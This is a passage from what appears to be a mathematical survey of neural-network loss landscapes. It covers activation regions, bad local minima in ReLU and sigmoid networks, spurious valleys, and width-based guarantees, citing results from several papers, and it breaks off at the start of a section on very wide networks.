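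### Regions without kinks, and the kinks between them

Write $A_{ij}=1$ if unit $i$ is on for example $j$, and 0 otherwise. All weights with the same on-off pattern $A$ form an activation region. Inside it, the output on example $j$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^m a_iA_{ij}\,w_i^\top x_j ,$$

which has no kink. The boundaries are the places where some $w_i^\top x_j$ is zero. For inputs in general position, a single unit has $2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$ possible patterns. With three examples in the plane that makes 6 per unit, and about 60 million regions for a network of ten units.

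If the output weights are fixed, the loss has no negative curvature away from the kinks, so every point there satisfies the curvature condition.

If the output weights are trained too, the loss can have negative curvature. Let $g_i=\frac1n\sum_j\delta_jA_{ij}x_j$, so the gradient with respect to $w_i$ is $a_ig_i$. When $a_i$ and $w_i$ move together, by $\alpha$ and $z$, the Hessian's quadratic form contains the term $2\alpha\,g_i^\top z$, and only such terms produce negative curvature. At a stationary point, a unit with $a_i\ne0$ has $g_i=0$ and contributes none. A unit with $a_i=0$ may have $g_i\ne0$, and the point is then a strict saddle, because moving $w_i$ alone doesn't change the loss. If every $g_i$ is zero, the point is a local minimum, since the loss is convex in the products $a_iw_i$. Smooth stationary points are therefore either local minima or strict saddles. Wu and colleagues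 prove a similar result at kinks for networks with a single output, showing that the loss falls quadratically along some straight line from every saddle. The exact claim therefore fails for these networks because of bad local minima, not degenerate saddles.

At a kink, the usual definition of an approximate second-order stationary point can go wrong in both directions. Take one unit with output weight 1 and two examples with inputs $1$ and $-1$. If both labels are $-1$, the loss is

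$$\tfrac14\big((|w|+1)^2+1\big).$$

The minimum is at $w=0$, but the slope has magnitude at least ½ everywhere else, so no other point near the minimum has a small gradient. If both labels are $+1$, the loss is $\tfrac14\big((|w|-1)^2+1\big)$, which has a local maximum at $w=0$ and falls with slope close to ½ on both sides near that point. Common software sets the derivative of the ReLU at zero to zero, so it would compute a gradient of exactly zero at this maximum.

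### Testing a point on a kink

In *Efficiently Testing Local Optimality and Escaping Saddles for ReLU Networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019) define a second-order stationary point by three conditions that cover both cases, and give an algorithm to check them.

1. Some weighted average of the gradients in the surrounding regions is zero.
2. The slope is non-negative in every direction.
3. In every direction with zero slope, the curvature is non-negative.

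The ridge in the example meets the first condition, because its two slopes average to zero, but fails the second.

The conditions are hard to check because, if $M$ pairs of a unit and an example sit exactly on a kink, up to $2^M$ regions can meet at the point, each with its own gradient and Hessian. Yun and colleagues first look for the weighted average by solving one small convex problem per unit. Within one region, the slope is a linear function of the direction, so they can check the second condition on the region's edges alone. Moving along an edge takes one example off a unit's kink and leaves that unit's other boundary examples on it, so the regions share only $2M$ edges in total. The third condition requires minimising a quadratic function that may not be convex, which is fast unless many edges have slope zero. The algorithm reports a local minimum, a second-order stationary point,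 or a direction in which the loss falls.

In 280 training runs on random data, with one or ten hidden units, Adam usually ended close to many kinks. With 1,000 input coordinates, ten units and 10,000 examples, about 1,058 pairs per run were within $10^{-5}$ of a kink, which creates far too many regions to check one by one. No run had more than three edges with slope zero, so the potentially slow part of the test would have been fast in all of these runs if the final weights had been exactly on the kinks. They were not, and rounding makes it practically impossible for them to be. The algorithm covers only exact points, and Yun and colleagues leave a version for approximate ones to future work.

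Wu and colleagues' run with 50 units also ended at a kink, and this point was a local minimum. A group of units had turned until their common boundary passed exactly through one training input.

### Bad minima from the best linear fit

Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, avoids dead units but not bad local minima, as Yun and colleagues proved in a 2018 paper. Their theorem covers every activation with a positive slope for positive inputs and a different, nonnegative slope for negative inputs, even if the slopes are as close as 1.001 and 1. The network has one hidden layer with at least two units, biases and a single output. If the inputs are distinct and no linear function (with a constant term) fits the labels exactly, the loss has infinitely many bad local minima, all with the loss of the best linear fit. Real data sets with more than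 $d+1$ examples almost always meet these conditions.

The idea is to turn every unit on for every example, so that the network is linear on the training set. Take inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 0 and 1. The best straight line is $\tfrac12x-\tfrac16$, with loss $1/36\approx0.028$. The network

$$\max\!\big(0,\;\tfrac12x+\tfrac56\big)-1$$

computes this line on all three examples, and its unit is on for each of them with room to spare. Give any further units an output weight of zero and a positive bias, so that they are on as well. After a small change to the weights, all units are still on and the network still computes a straight line on the examples, which can't beat the best one. The point is therefore a local minimum at every width. Yet the single unit $\max(0,x-1)$ fits all three labels. Multiplying a unit's hidden weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same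 number gives another such minimum, hence the infinitely many.

For general data, the harder step is to prove that the network can do better than the linear fit. Yun and colleagues construct a better network by hand. Christof and Kowalczyk found that the universal approximation theorem, by which sums of enough units can approximate any continuous function, already implies that one exists. For one hidden layer, the argument starts with a network in which one unit computes the linear fit and a second unit has a small output weight, positive or negative. To first order, the second unit changes the loss in proportion to the average product of the residual and that unit's output. If no second unit lowered the loss, that average would be zero for every unit, and so for every sum of units. But some sum of units matches the residuals, so the residuals would all have to be zero, and the labels would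 be a linear function of the inputs.

Christof and Kowalczyk extend the result to networks of any depth with at least two units per layer, to most differentiable losses, and to every continuous activation that is linear on some interval but not a polynomial. The bad minima form a set of dimension at least $p-d-1$, since only the $d+1$ coefficients of the linear function are fixed.

In the example, a path leads out of the minimum without ever increasing the loss. If a second unit has output weight zero, its hidden weights can move, without changing the loss, to values where the unit computes $\max(0,x-1)$. Raising its output weight then lowers the loss. Like the escape path in the polynomial networks, this path is flat at first.

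### When the residuals have to vanish

In both counterexamples, all units do the same thing: either they are all off or they are all on. More varied patterns are much better, for a reason that needs only linear algebra. At a smooth stationary point where no output weight is zero,

$$\sum_{j=1}^nA_{ij}\,\delta_j\,x_j=0\qquad\text{for every unit } i .$$

These $md$ equations are linear in the $n$ residuals. Let $G$ be the $md\times n$ matrix whose column $j$ stacks the vectors $A_{1j}x_j,\dots,A_{mj}x_j$. The equations are then $G\delta=0$. If $G$ has rank $n$, which requires $md\ge n$, the residuals are all zero and so is the loss.

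$G=0$ when every unit is off, so the equations do not constrain the residuals. When every unit is on, $G$ consists of $m$ copies of the same $d$ rows, so extra units do not raise its rank. In the example with inputs 0, 1 and 2, each unit has two hidden parameters (a weight and a bias), and the all-on pattern gives rank 2. One unit that is on only for the third example raises the rank to 3. Its equations force the third residual to zero, and the equations of an all-on unit then force the other two to zero.

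An approximate version follows at once. If every output weight has absolute value at least $\alpha$ and the smallest singular value of $G$ is $s>0$, a gradient of length at most $\varepsilon$ implies

$$L\le\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{2\alpha^2s^2}.$$

The bound resembles the one for squared activation, with $s$ in place of $\sigma$, but it follows from the gradient alone, whereas the earlier bound used only the curvature. The more serious difference is that $\sigma$ depends only on the data, while $s$ also depends on the region and can be zero.

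Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, change the model so that $G$ has full rank everywhere. They multiply the slope of a leaky ReLU by a random factor for each unit and each example. The factors come from a continuous distribution, as in some versions of dropout, but stay fixed during training. This makes every entry of the pattern matrix a generic number. A matrix built like $G$ from generic numbers has rank $n$ whenever $n\le md$, and since there are only finitely many patterns, this holds for all of them at once. So for almost all inputs and noise factors, every differentiable local minimum has zero loss. The required width is only $n/d$, which is ten units for 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions.

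The theorem doesn't contradict the one by Yun and colleagues, because the noise makes a network nonlinear even when all its units are on. The noise helps less with approximate points. If it changes the slopes by only a small fraction $\tau$, the gradient and any negative curvature at a former bad minimum are at most of order $\tau$, so the point would still pass a test with a larger tolerance. Soudry and Carmon describe the noise as purely a device for the proof.

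Their experiments used ordinary ReLUs without noise, on random data and on subsets of MNIST, with as many hidden units as input coordinates. With one hidden layer, the classification error reached zero once the number of hidden-layer weights exceeded the number of examples. $G$ had full rank in every such run they report, though not always in networks with fewer than about 20 units. So randomly initialized networks of moderate size seem to have patterns varied enough for the argument to work, and the noise substitutes for that variety.

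### Counting good regions

Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, drop the noise and accept that some regions are bad. They ask what share of the $2^{nm}$ possible patterns gives $G$ less than full rank. For almost every data set, the share is at most $\eta$ if $m$ is at least $n/d$ and at least a constant times $\log(n/\eta)$. In all other regions, every smooth stationary point with nonzero output weights has zero loss. (The published condition has $\log(n/(\eta d))$ instead. That is too weak when $d$ is close to $n$: a random pattern leaves a given example off for every unit with probability $2^{-m}$, and nothing then constrains its residual.)

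The $n/d$ comes from a construction that splits the examples into $d$ groups of at most $m$ and sets every input in group $k$ to the coordinate vector $e_k$. $G$ then consists of $d$ separate blocks of zeros and ones, each with at most $m$ columns. The probability that a random square matrix of zeros and ones is singular shrinks exponentially with its size, so for most patterns all the blocks have linearly independent columns. For each such pattern, the polynomial argument used for tensor squares extends the result from this one set of inputs to almost all inputs.

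However, most of the patterns in this count may not occur for any weight vector. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, fewer than one in $10^{160}$ of a unit's $2^{1000}$ patterns occurs. The conclusion of a theorem that allows 1% of exceptions could therefore be false in every region that does occur. When $d\ge n$, all patterns occur, but then a linear function can fit the labels.

For inputs on a line, Karhadkar and colleagues can count only the patterns that occur. A unit with a bias is on for all examples to one side of a threshold, which gives $2n$ patterns. $G$ has full rank if the units between them cover enough different thresholds. Picking a region at random amounts to drawing one of the $2n$ patterns for each unit, as a collector draws coupons, and the question is how many draws it takes to get all the coupons needed. A particular pattern is still missing after $m$ draws with probability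 at most $e^{-m/(2n)}$. For $n$ required patterns, the chance that any is missing is at most $ne^{-m/(2n)}$, which is below $\eta$ once

$$m\ge2n\log\frac n\eta .$$

For 100 examples and $\eta=0.01$, this requires about 1,840 units, but the result for inputs on a line also covers local minima where the loss is not differentiable. Karhadkar and colleagues leave open input dimensions between 1 and $n$.

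Regions also differ greatly in size, which a count ignores. For two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radian, a unit is on for only one of them in two of its four possible activation patterns, but only about 3% of weight directions produce those two patterns. In the five-example data set of Wu and colleagues, the all-off and all-on patterns are two of the ten patterns but cover 56% of weight directions.

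Karhadkar and colleagues therefore also prove a version by volume, for random Gaussian weights. Let $a\in\{0,1\}^n$ be the pattern of a random unit, and suppose that for every nonzero vector $u$, the sum $u^\top a$ is nonzero with probability at least $\gamma$. Then $m\ge\frac8{\gamma^2}\log\frac d\eta+\frac2\gamma\big(\frac nd+1\big)$ ensures full rank with probability $1-\eta$, where the derivatives with respect to the output weights also count towards the rank. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, then $\gamma$ is at most $\theta/\pi$, so near-duplicate inputs weaken this guarantee, as they did the squared-activation bound. At 0.1 radian, with $d=100$ and $\eta=0.01$, the guarantee requires more than 70,000 units.

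Even the version by volume only describes where training starts. Gradient descent moves from region to region, and a good region may contain no stationary point, in which case training passes through it. Whether training ends in a good region depends on the dynamics of gradient descent, which can't be determined by counting regions or measuring their volume.

### Weight decay needs far more width

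Without a penalty, any weights that fit the data are a global minimum, so good regions are easy to come by. Weight decay singles out the fits with the smallest weights. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, work out how much more width this takes. If $m$ is at least of order

$$\min(n^d,2^n)\,\log\frac n\eta ,$$

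then all but a share $\eta$ of the regions that occur contain a global minimum of the penalised loss on their closure, and no bad local minimum. With squared activation and one output sign, weight decay needed only $m\ge d$.

The proof is another coupon-collector argument. Some optimal network has at most $n+1$ active units, all with different patterns, where the pattern now includes the sign of the output weight. A region that has a unit for each of these patterns contains the optimal network, because its remaining units can shrink to zero. Such a region also has no bad minima. Within it, the network is linear in the products $b_i=a_iw_i$, and at a minimum $|a_i|=\|w_i\|$, so a unit's penalty is proportional to $\|b_i\|$ and the problem is convex in the $b_i$.

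The $n+1$ winning patterns still have to be drawn from the $4\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$ patterns that occur. For 100 examples in ten dimensions, there are about 8 trillion such patterns, and the width has to exceed that number. Without weight decay, the corresponding figure in Karhadkar and colleagues' result is $n/d=10$, although their count includes patterns that never occur.

For some data the enormous width is unavoidable. If the inputs are perpendicular to one another, the optimal network needs a positive unit that is active on every example with a positive label and a negative unit that is active on every example with a negative label. Let $n^*$ be the size of the larger group. If the penalty isn't too strong, at most a fraction $m2^{-n^*}$ of the regions contain a global minimum. Gradient flow can't correct a bad initialization, because it never changes a unit's activation pattern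 when the inputs are perpendicular. With 40 examples, half of them positive, and 1,000 units with random starting directions, the chance of reaching the global minimum is below 0.1%.

Boursier and colleagues also sampled regions for small random data sets. On Gaussian inputs with labels from a ten-unit teacher, almost every region contained a global minimum once the width passed the number of patterns. Below that width few did, but only around a tenth contained a bad local minimum. On perpendicular inputs, nearly every region contained either a global minimum or a bad local minimum. They acknowledge that their theorem counts regions without weighting them by size. When they sampled regions by drawing Gaussian weights, so that larger regions came up more often, the results looked similar.

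The starting weights matter as well as the width. Boursier and colleagues construct data sets with as many examples as dimensions, in which a single teacher unit produces the labels but a network with several different units fits them with smaller weights. If the random starting weights are small enough and the penalty is weak enough, all the active units line up and the network ends up computing a single ReLU unit. This happens with high probability at any large width, and the endpoint isn't a global minimum of the penalised loss. It is a local minimum only if no unit has shrunk to zero. In a wide network some units almost always have, and the endpoint is then a saddle, because regrowing a zero unit can reduce the total size of the weights without increasing the error. Boursier and colleagues note the condition in a remark, although they present the result as convergence to a bad local minimum.

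"Bad" here refers to the penalised loss and doesn't imply a high training error. In the single-unit example, the mean squared error is at most $\lambda^2/\mu$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\frac1n\sum_jx_jx_j^\top$. For perpendicular inputs, Boursier and colleagues cite a proof that about $\log n$ units are enough for gradient flow without weight decay to fit the labels exactly. In their own runs on the single-unit data, with 100 hidden units and $\lambda=10^{-5}$, the mean squared error was around $10^{-8}$ from both large and small starting weights. The runs from large starting weights ended with smaller weights, spread over three directions instead of one.

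## Smooth activations: bad local minima at every width

Sigmoid networks also have bad local minima at every width, and three training examples are enough to produce one. The bad minima of ReLU networks on a finite training set came from intervals where the activation is flat or exactly linear. A sigmoid has no such interval, because it is smooth and strictly increasing, and its second derivative is zero only at the origin.

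### Three examples with a bump

Take the inputs $-1$, $0$ and $1$ with labels 0, 1 and 0. The network is

$$\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\varphi(w_ix+b_i),\qquad \varphi(t)=\frac1{1+e^{-t}},$$

with all weights and biases trained. Set every hidden weight $w_i$ to zero, every bias to $-\ln2\approx-0.69$, and the output weights to any positive numbers that add up to 1. Since $\varphi(-\ln 2)=\tfrac13$, the network outputs ⅓ on every example. That is the best constant prediction, with loss $\tfrac19$.

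No small change to the parameters improves on this. The sigmoid is convex wherever its argument is negative. As long as the output weights stay positive and every $w_ix+b_i$ stays negative on the three examples, the output is a sum of convex functions, so its middle value is at most the average of the two outer ones. The labels violate this constraint, and the best fit that satisfies it is the constant ⅓. The loss is therefore at least $\tfrac19$ for all nearby parameters, whatever the network's width.

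Parameters farther away give much lower training error. The two-unit network $\varphi(kx+\tfrac k2)-\varphi(kx-\tfrac k2)$ gets arbitrarily close to the labels as $k$ grows, and three units can fit them exactly. So the point is a bad local minimum, and it passes the second-order test at every tolerance.

In their paper on small nonlinearities, Yun and colleagues had already used this pattern of labels (0 at both ends of a line segment and 1 at its midpoint) to construct a bad local minimum for a network with two hidden units. It works for sigmoid, tanh and several other activations. In *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, Ding, Li and Sun (2019) showed that for a sigmoid network of any width and any three or more distinct scalar inputs, some choice of labels gives the loss a bad local minimum.

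They first conjectured, and tried to prove, that wide networks with suitable activations have no bad local minima. Their proof worked for one or two training examples but failed for three, and trying to repair it led them to the counterexample.

### The general construction

With $d$ input coordinates, the recipe is the same. Set all hidden weights to zero, all biases to a common value $b$, and all output weights to positive numbers that add up to 1. The network then outputs $\varphi(b)$ on every example. Now choose the labels so that the residuals $\delta_j=\varphi(b)-y_j$ satisfy

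$$\sum_j\delta_j=0,\qquad \sum_j\delta_jx_j=0,\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_j\delta_j\,x_jx_j^\top\ \text{positive definite}.$$

This assumes $\varphi''(b)>0$. If $\varphi''(b)<0$, $M$ must be negative definite instead. Ding and colleagues make $M$ diagonal, so the mixed second moments of the residuals are zero and the pure ones have the same sign.

After a small move, let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the output on example $j$. The loss changes by

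$$\frac1n\sum_j\delta_j\Delta_j+\frac1{2n}\sum_j\Delta_j^2 ,$$

so it can fall only if the first sum is negative. To evaluate that sum, expand each unit's output in powers of its new hidden weights $w_i$, around its new bias $b_i$. The constant terms drop out because the residuals add up to zero, and the linear terms drop out because $\sum_j\delta_jx_j=0$. What remains is

$$\sum_j\delta_j\Delta_j\approx\frac n2\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\varphi''(b_i)\,w_i^\top Mw_i ,$$

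which is positive unless every $w_i$ is zero. The neglected terms are small compared with $\|w_i\|^2$, so they can't reverse the sign. Changes to the biases and output weights alone only shift the constant output, and the constant is already the best one.

The same idea works at any depth. Ding and colleagues set the first layer's weights to zero, make the later weights positive, and choose the biases so that every unit in every layer receives the same input. The only condition on width is that the last hidden layer has at least two units.

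### How many examples it takes

The theorem covers almost all inputs, provided that

$$n>\frac{d^2+3d}2 .$$

This is a count of monomials. In $d$ variables there are $d$ linear monomials and $d(d+1)/2$ quadratic ones, for a total of $(d^2+3d)/2$, plus one for the constant. The values of each monomial on the $n$ examples form a vector. If these vectors are linearly independent, we can choose residuals with any prescribed moments up to second order. Independence requires at least as many examples as monomials.

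In 100 dimensions, the theorem starts at 5,151 examples, while the zero-loss guarantee for squared activation with fixed output weights of both signs covers at most $d(d+1)/2=5{,}050$. This gap comes only from the biases. A bias acts as a weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, so giving the squared-activation network biases replaces $d$ by $d+1$ in its guarantee and raises the limit to 5,151. Both theorems then apply to the same inputs at exactly 5,151 examples, so the difference in the amount of data covered is not what keeps the two results from contradicting each other.

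Bad minima also don't need that much data. Suppose one input $p$ lies inside the simplex spanned by $d+1$ others, so that $p=\sum_j\lambda_jx_j$ with positive $\lambda_j$ that add up to 1. If the residuals are proportional to $\lambda_j$ at the corners and to $-1$ at $p$, they add up to zero and have no linear moment, and $M$ is a positive multiple of the covariance matrix of the corners, which is positive definite. So $d+2$ examples can be enough, or 102 in 100 dimensions. In one dimension this is the example with the bump, since one of any three distinct numbers lies between the other two. Ding and colleagues need the larger threshold to cover almost all inputs, including those where no point lies inside such a simplex.

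### Which activations escape

The theorem requires a point $b$ near which the activation $\varphi$ has a continuous second derivative and at which $\varphi$, $\varphi'$ and $\varphi''$ are all nonzero. Every activation with a continuous second derivative has such a point unless its graph is a straight line, so the sigmoid, tanh, softplus and Swish all qualify. If the graph is not a straight line, $\varphi''$ is nonzero on some interval, where $\varphi'$ can vanish at most once and $\varphi$ at most twice, so suitable points remain. The theorem cannot apply to linear networks, because all their local minima are global. It also does not apply to ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, but these have the bad minima described earlier.

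A squared-activation network with biases and trained output weights has bad local minima at every width of two or more, because at $b=1$ the activation's value is 1 and its first two derivatives are 2. Yun and colleagues also list the quadratic activation among those covered by their two-unit example.

Fixed output weights protect the network in the positive theorem from bad local minima. The labels 0, 1 and 0 in the example are the values of $1-x^2$. Squared units with positive output weights can only bend the output upwards, so they can't produce this function near the constructed point. In Ge and colleagues' network, the units with output weights fixed at $-1$ can bend the output downwards.

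### The claim about $n$ hidden units

Yu and Chen stated in 1995 that a sigmoid network with at least $n$ hidden units has no bad local minima, as long as the training examples all differ in some input coordinate. A survey the following year treated this as one of the main results on training neural networks. The sigmoid example with three inputs and three or more hidden units contradicts this theorem, which had been in the literature for more than two decades.

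Sun and colleagues locate the gap in the proof. Yu and Chen correctly showed that an arbitrarily small change to any weights can reach a point from which the loss strictly decreases along some path to a global minimum. The outputs of the $m$ hidden units on the $n$ examples form an $m\times n$ matrix. If its rank is $n$, the output weights can be chosen to fit any labels. With the hidden weights held fixed, the loss is a convex function of the output weights, so it decreases along the straight line to the weights that fit. If the rank is lower, an arbitrarily small change to the hidden weights can raise it to $n$.

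Yu and Chen concluded that no point with positive loss could be a local minimum. That doesn't follow, because the tiny change may raise the loss slightly, and the path may have to go a long way before the loss falls below its original value. In the example with the bump, if the changed hidden weights have size 0.01, a single unit needs an output weight of about $-270{,}000$ to bend the output as much as the labels require. The loss can't drop below $\tfrac19$ until some output weight becomes negative or some unit leaves the convex part of the sigmoid. No nearby point has lower loss, so the original point is a local minimum.

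### A shelf on a slope

A loss with a single weight $w$ might fall to height 1 at $w=-3$, stay flat until $w=-1$, and then fall to zero. No point near $w=-2$ is lower, so $w=-2$ is a local minimum, and it is a bad one because the loss reaches zero elsewhere. But a path from $w=-2$ can cross the flat stretch and continue downhill without ever climbing. If the loss rose again at $w=-1$, the flat stretch would be the floor of a pit, and leaving it would require a climb. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, illustrate both cases and prove that enough width removes the pits. Flat stretches that can be left without climbing can remain, and the bad minimum in the example with the bump lies on one.

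Li and colleagues define a basin as a closed and bounded set of weights such that all points just outside it have strictly higher loss. They prove that if the last hidden layer has at least $n$ units, every basin contains a global minimum. The theorem holds for any depth, any continuous activation and any convex loss, provided that some input coordinate has a different value for every example. The conclusion can fail with $n-1$ units. For any distinct scalar inputs, they construct labels and an activation for which a one-hidden-layer network of that width has a strict bad local minimum, a single point surrounded by higher loss.

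*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) uses a related notion, the spurious valley. A spurious valley is a connected piece of the set of weights with loss at most $c$, for some $c$, that contains no global minimum. A loss has no spurious valleys exactly when every starting point has a continuous path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. A loss can have a spurious valley without a bad basin, for instance if it keeps decreasing as the weights go to infinity but never gets as low as the minimum elsewhere.

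For two-layer networks with any continuous activation, Venturi and colleagues prove that no spurious valleys exist once $m\ge n$. One construction of the path avoids the tiny change that spoiled the older proof. If the matrix of hidden outputs has rank below $n$, some unit's outputs are a linear combination of the others'. Shifting that unit's output weight onto those other units leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and its hidden weights can then move freely, as on the escape paths described earlier. Moving them to where the unit's outputs are no longer a combination of the others' raises the rank, and this is repeated until the rank is $n$. The loss stays constant until the last step, which adjusts the output weights to fit the labels.

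In the example, all units compute the same constant, so the loss depends only on the sum of their output weights. Changing these weights from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to $(2,-1)$ keeps the loss at $\tfrac19$, and the second unit can then bend the output downwards.

Requiring $m\ge n$ does not rule out spurious valleys when data is unlimited. For most non-polynomial activations, Venturi and colleagues construct input distributions whose population loss has spurious valleys at every width. They also show that, for activations such as the ReLU, these valleys matter less as the network widens, because a path of non-increasing loss very probably leads from a random start to within roughly $1/m$ of the minimum loss.

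Bad minima and bad valleys are still easy to mix up. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) introduces a proposition about spurious valleys by saying that it rules out spurious local minima in wide shallow networks. For the question of approximate second-order stationary points, the difference is decisive. A shelf passes the second-order test even if a path of non-increasing loss leads off it, and gradient descent has no slope to follow across it. (Training can still succeed if it never reaches the shelf, as one can prove for very wide networks with suitable starting weights.)

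### Duplicating a hidden unit

Many such shelves come from units that compute the same thing. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) starts with a network at a stationary point and replaces one hidden unit, with hidden weights $w$ and output weight $a$, by several copies. Each copy keeps $w$ and gets output weight $\lambda_ia$, where the $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 but may be negative. For any such $\lambda_i$, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. A single stationary point thus becomes a flat set of stationary points, whose dimension is one less than the number of copies.

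A $d\times d$ matrix determines which of these points are minima. Ding and colleagues call it the inner Hessian of the duplicated unit. With the loss averaged over examples, it is

$$H=\frac an\sum_{j=1}^n\delta_j\,\varphi''(w^\top x_j)\,x_jx_j^\top .$$

This is the part of the unit's curvature that comes from the residuals and can be negative. For the squared activation it is $2aM$. For other activations each unit has its own version, because $\varphi''$ weights the examples differently from unit to unit.

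Two copies show how it works. Give them shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and move their hidden weights by $(1-\lambda)z$ and $-\lambda z$. As with a split ReLU unit, the first-order effects on the output cancel. The second-order terms give the loss the curvature

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,z^\top Hz$$

along this direction. If both shares are positive, the curvature has the same sign as $z^\top Hz$. If one share is negative, it has the opposite sign.

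When the original point is a local minimum with positive loss, Ding and colleagues obtain three outcomes for any number of copies.

| Inner Hessian of the duplicated unit | Shares that give a local minimum | Equal halves | Shares 2 and $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive definite | all positive | minimum | saddle |
| Negative definite | one positive, all others negative | saddle | minimum |
| Eigenvalues of both signs | none | saddle | saddle |

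All other shares give saddles. If the original point is a saddle, so is every point of the flat set. If the duplicated unit's outputs don't respond to small changes in its hidden weights, as with a dead ReLU unit, every point of the flat set is a minimum.

A positive definite inner Hessian also explains why bad minima of wide networks are not confined to exceptional labels. In the example with the bump, the labels have to satisfy exact equations, and changing the last label from 0 to 0.1 gives the constructed point a nonzero gradient. For sigmoid networks with at least six scalar inputs and at least as many hidden units as inputs, Ding and colleagues proved in 2019 that the set of labels with bad minima has positive volume. They start from a strict local minimum of a one-unit network, which persists under any small enough change to the data. They then split that unit into $m$ copies with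 positive shares, and the result is still a local minimum. This minimum is bad because the wide network can fit the labels.

### Widening a network that is stuck

Widening a network may not let training escape a bad local minimum. If a unit is split into equal halves and its inner Hessian is positive definite, the wider network is also at a local minimum, with the same loss. Setting one share to exactly zero instead helps little, because the point becomes a degenerate saddle where the loss falls only at third order.

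Three copies with shares $1$, $1$ and $-1$ always give a strict saddle if the inner Hessian $H$ isn't zero. Let $z$ be a unit eigenvector of $H$ whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value $h$. If the eigenvalue is negative, move the first two copies by $z$ and $-z$. If it is positive, move the three copies by $z$, $z$ and $2z$. The first-order effects cancel in both cases, and after scaling the direction to length one, the curvature is $-h$ in the first case and $-h/3$ in the second. So the smallest eigenvalue of the wider network's Hessian is at most $-h/3$.

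That still doesn't bound the loss, because $h$ can be small when the loss is not. In the example with the bump, two units with output weights 2 and $-1$ sit at a strict saddle with loss $\tfrac19$. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue there is about $-0.0086$, so a test with a curvature tolerance of 0.01 would accept the saddle along with the minima. For squared activation, this can't happen when the data are well-conditioned, because a small $M$ forces every residual to be small. With other activations, positive and negative values of $\varphi''$ can make the terms of $H$ cancel while the residuals stay large.

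Adding a new unit is simpler than copying an old one. If the new unit has random hidden weights $w$, a random bias $b$ and output weight zero, the network's outputs don't change at first. The derivative of the loss with respect to the new output weight is $\frac1n\sum_j\delta_j\varphi(w^\top x_j+b)$. For a sigmoid and distinct inputs, this is nonzero for almost every choice of $w$ and $b$ unless all the residuals are zero, so gradient descent can move again immediately. But the derivative may be small, and gradient descent may stop at another bad minimum with a lower loss.

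## Very wide networks near their random starting weights

Sigmoid and ReLU networks have bad local minima at every width, but a training run visits only a small part of weight space. If the run starts and stays in a region where a small gradient guarantees a low loss, bad local minima elsewhere don't affect it. From 2018 on, several groups proved that this happens when very wide networks are trained from random starting weights. Most of these proofs use only the gradient.

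### When a small gradient is enough

Let $\delta$ be the vector of all $n$ residuals and $J$ the Jacobian, the matrix whose row $j$ is the gradient of the network's output on example $j$ with respect to all $p$ weights. It is convenient here to drop the average and write $L=\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$, which is $n$ times the earlier loss. By the chain rule, $\nabla L=J^\top\delta$, so

$$\|\nabla L\|^2=\delta^\top JJ^\top\delta\;\ge\;\lambda\,\|\delta\|^2=2\lambda L,\qquad \lambda=\lambda_{\min}(JJ^\top).$$

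A point whose gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$ therefore has $L\le\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda)$, whatever its curvature. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2021) builds a general theory of wide networks on this inequality. The $n\times n$ matrix $JJ^\top$ is the tangent kernel. The earlier bound for ReLU activation regions, which uses the singular value $s$, is a special case.

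Every stationary point with positive loss has a singular tangent kernel. In the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, the kernel is the number $u^2+v^2$, which vanishes only at the saddle. In the sigmoid example with labels 0, 1 and 0, every column of $J$ at the bad minimum is a multiple of $(1,1,1)$ or $(-1,0,1)$, and both are perpendicular to the residual vector $\tfrac13(1,-2,1)$. Liu and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the kernel is singular at a point, some choice of labels makes that point stationary with positive loss. So a guarantee that holds for all labels has to exclude every point where the kernel is singular.

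Counting parameters suggests that singular points are rare. If $p>n$, they should form a set of dimension about $n-1$ in a space of dimension $p$. This is only a heuristic, and it can fail badly for ReLU networks, since $J$ is zero throughout the region where all units are off.

The same inequality limits how far the weights move during training. Under gradient flow they move at speed $\|J^\top\delta\|$, while $\|\delta\|$ falls at a rate of at least $\sqrt\lambda$ times that speed. Their path therefore has length at most $\|\delta_0\|/\sqrt\lambda$, where $\delta_0$ is the initial residual vector. If the smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda$ throughout a ball of that radius around the starting weights, the weights stay in the ball and the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

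In the two-weight loss, a run from $u=2$, $v=0$ has residual $-1$, and the kernel $u^2+v^2$ is at least 1 everywhere within distance 1 of the start, so the run reaches zero loss without leaving that disc. A run from $u=10$, $v=-10$ starts much farther from the saddle but has residual $-101$. The argument fails for this run because the kernel is not large enough relative to the initial error, and gradient flow follows the line $u=-v$ into the saddle.

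### What width and random weights add

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study the ReLU network

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\max(0,w_i^\top x),$$

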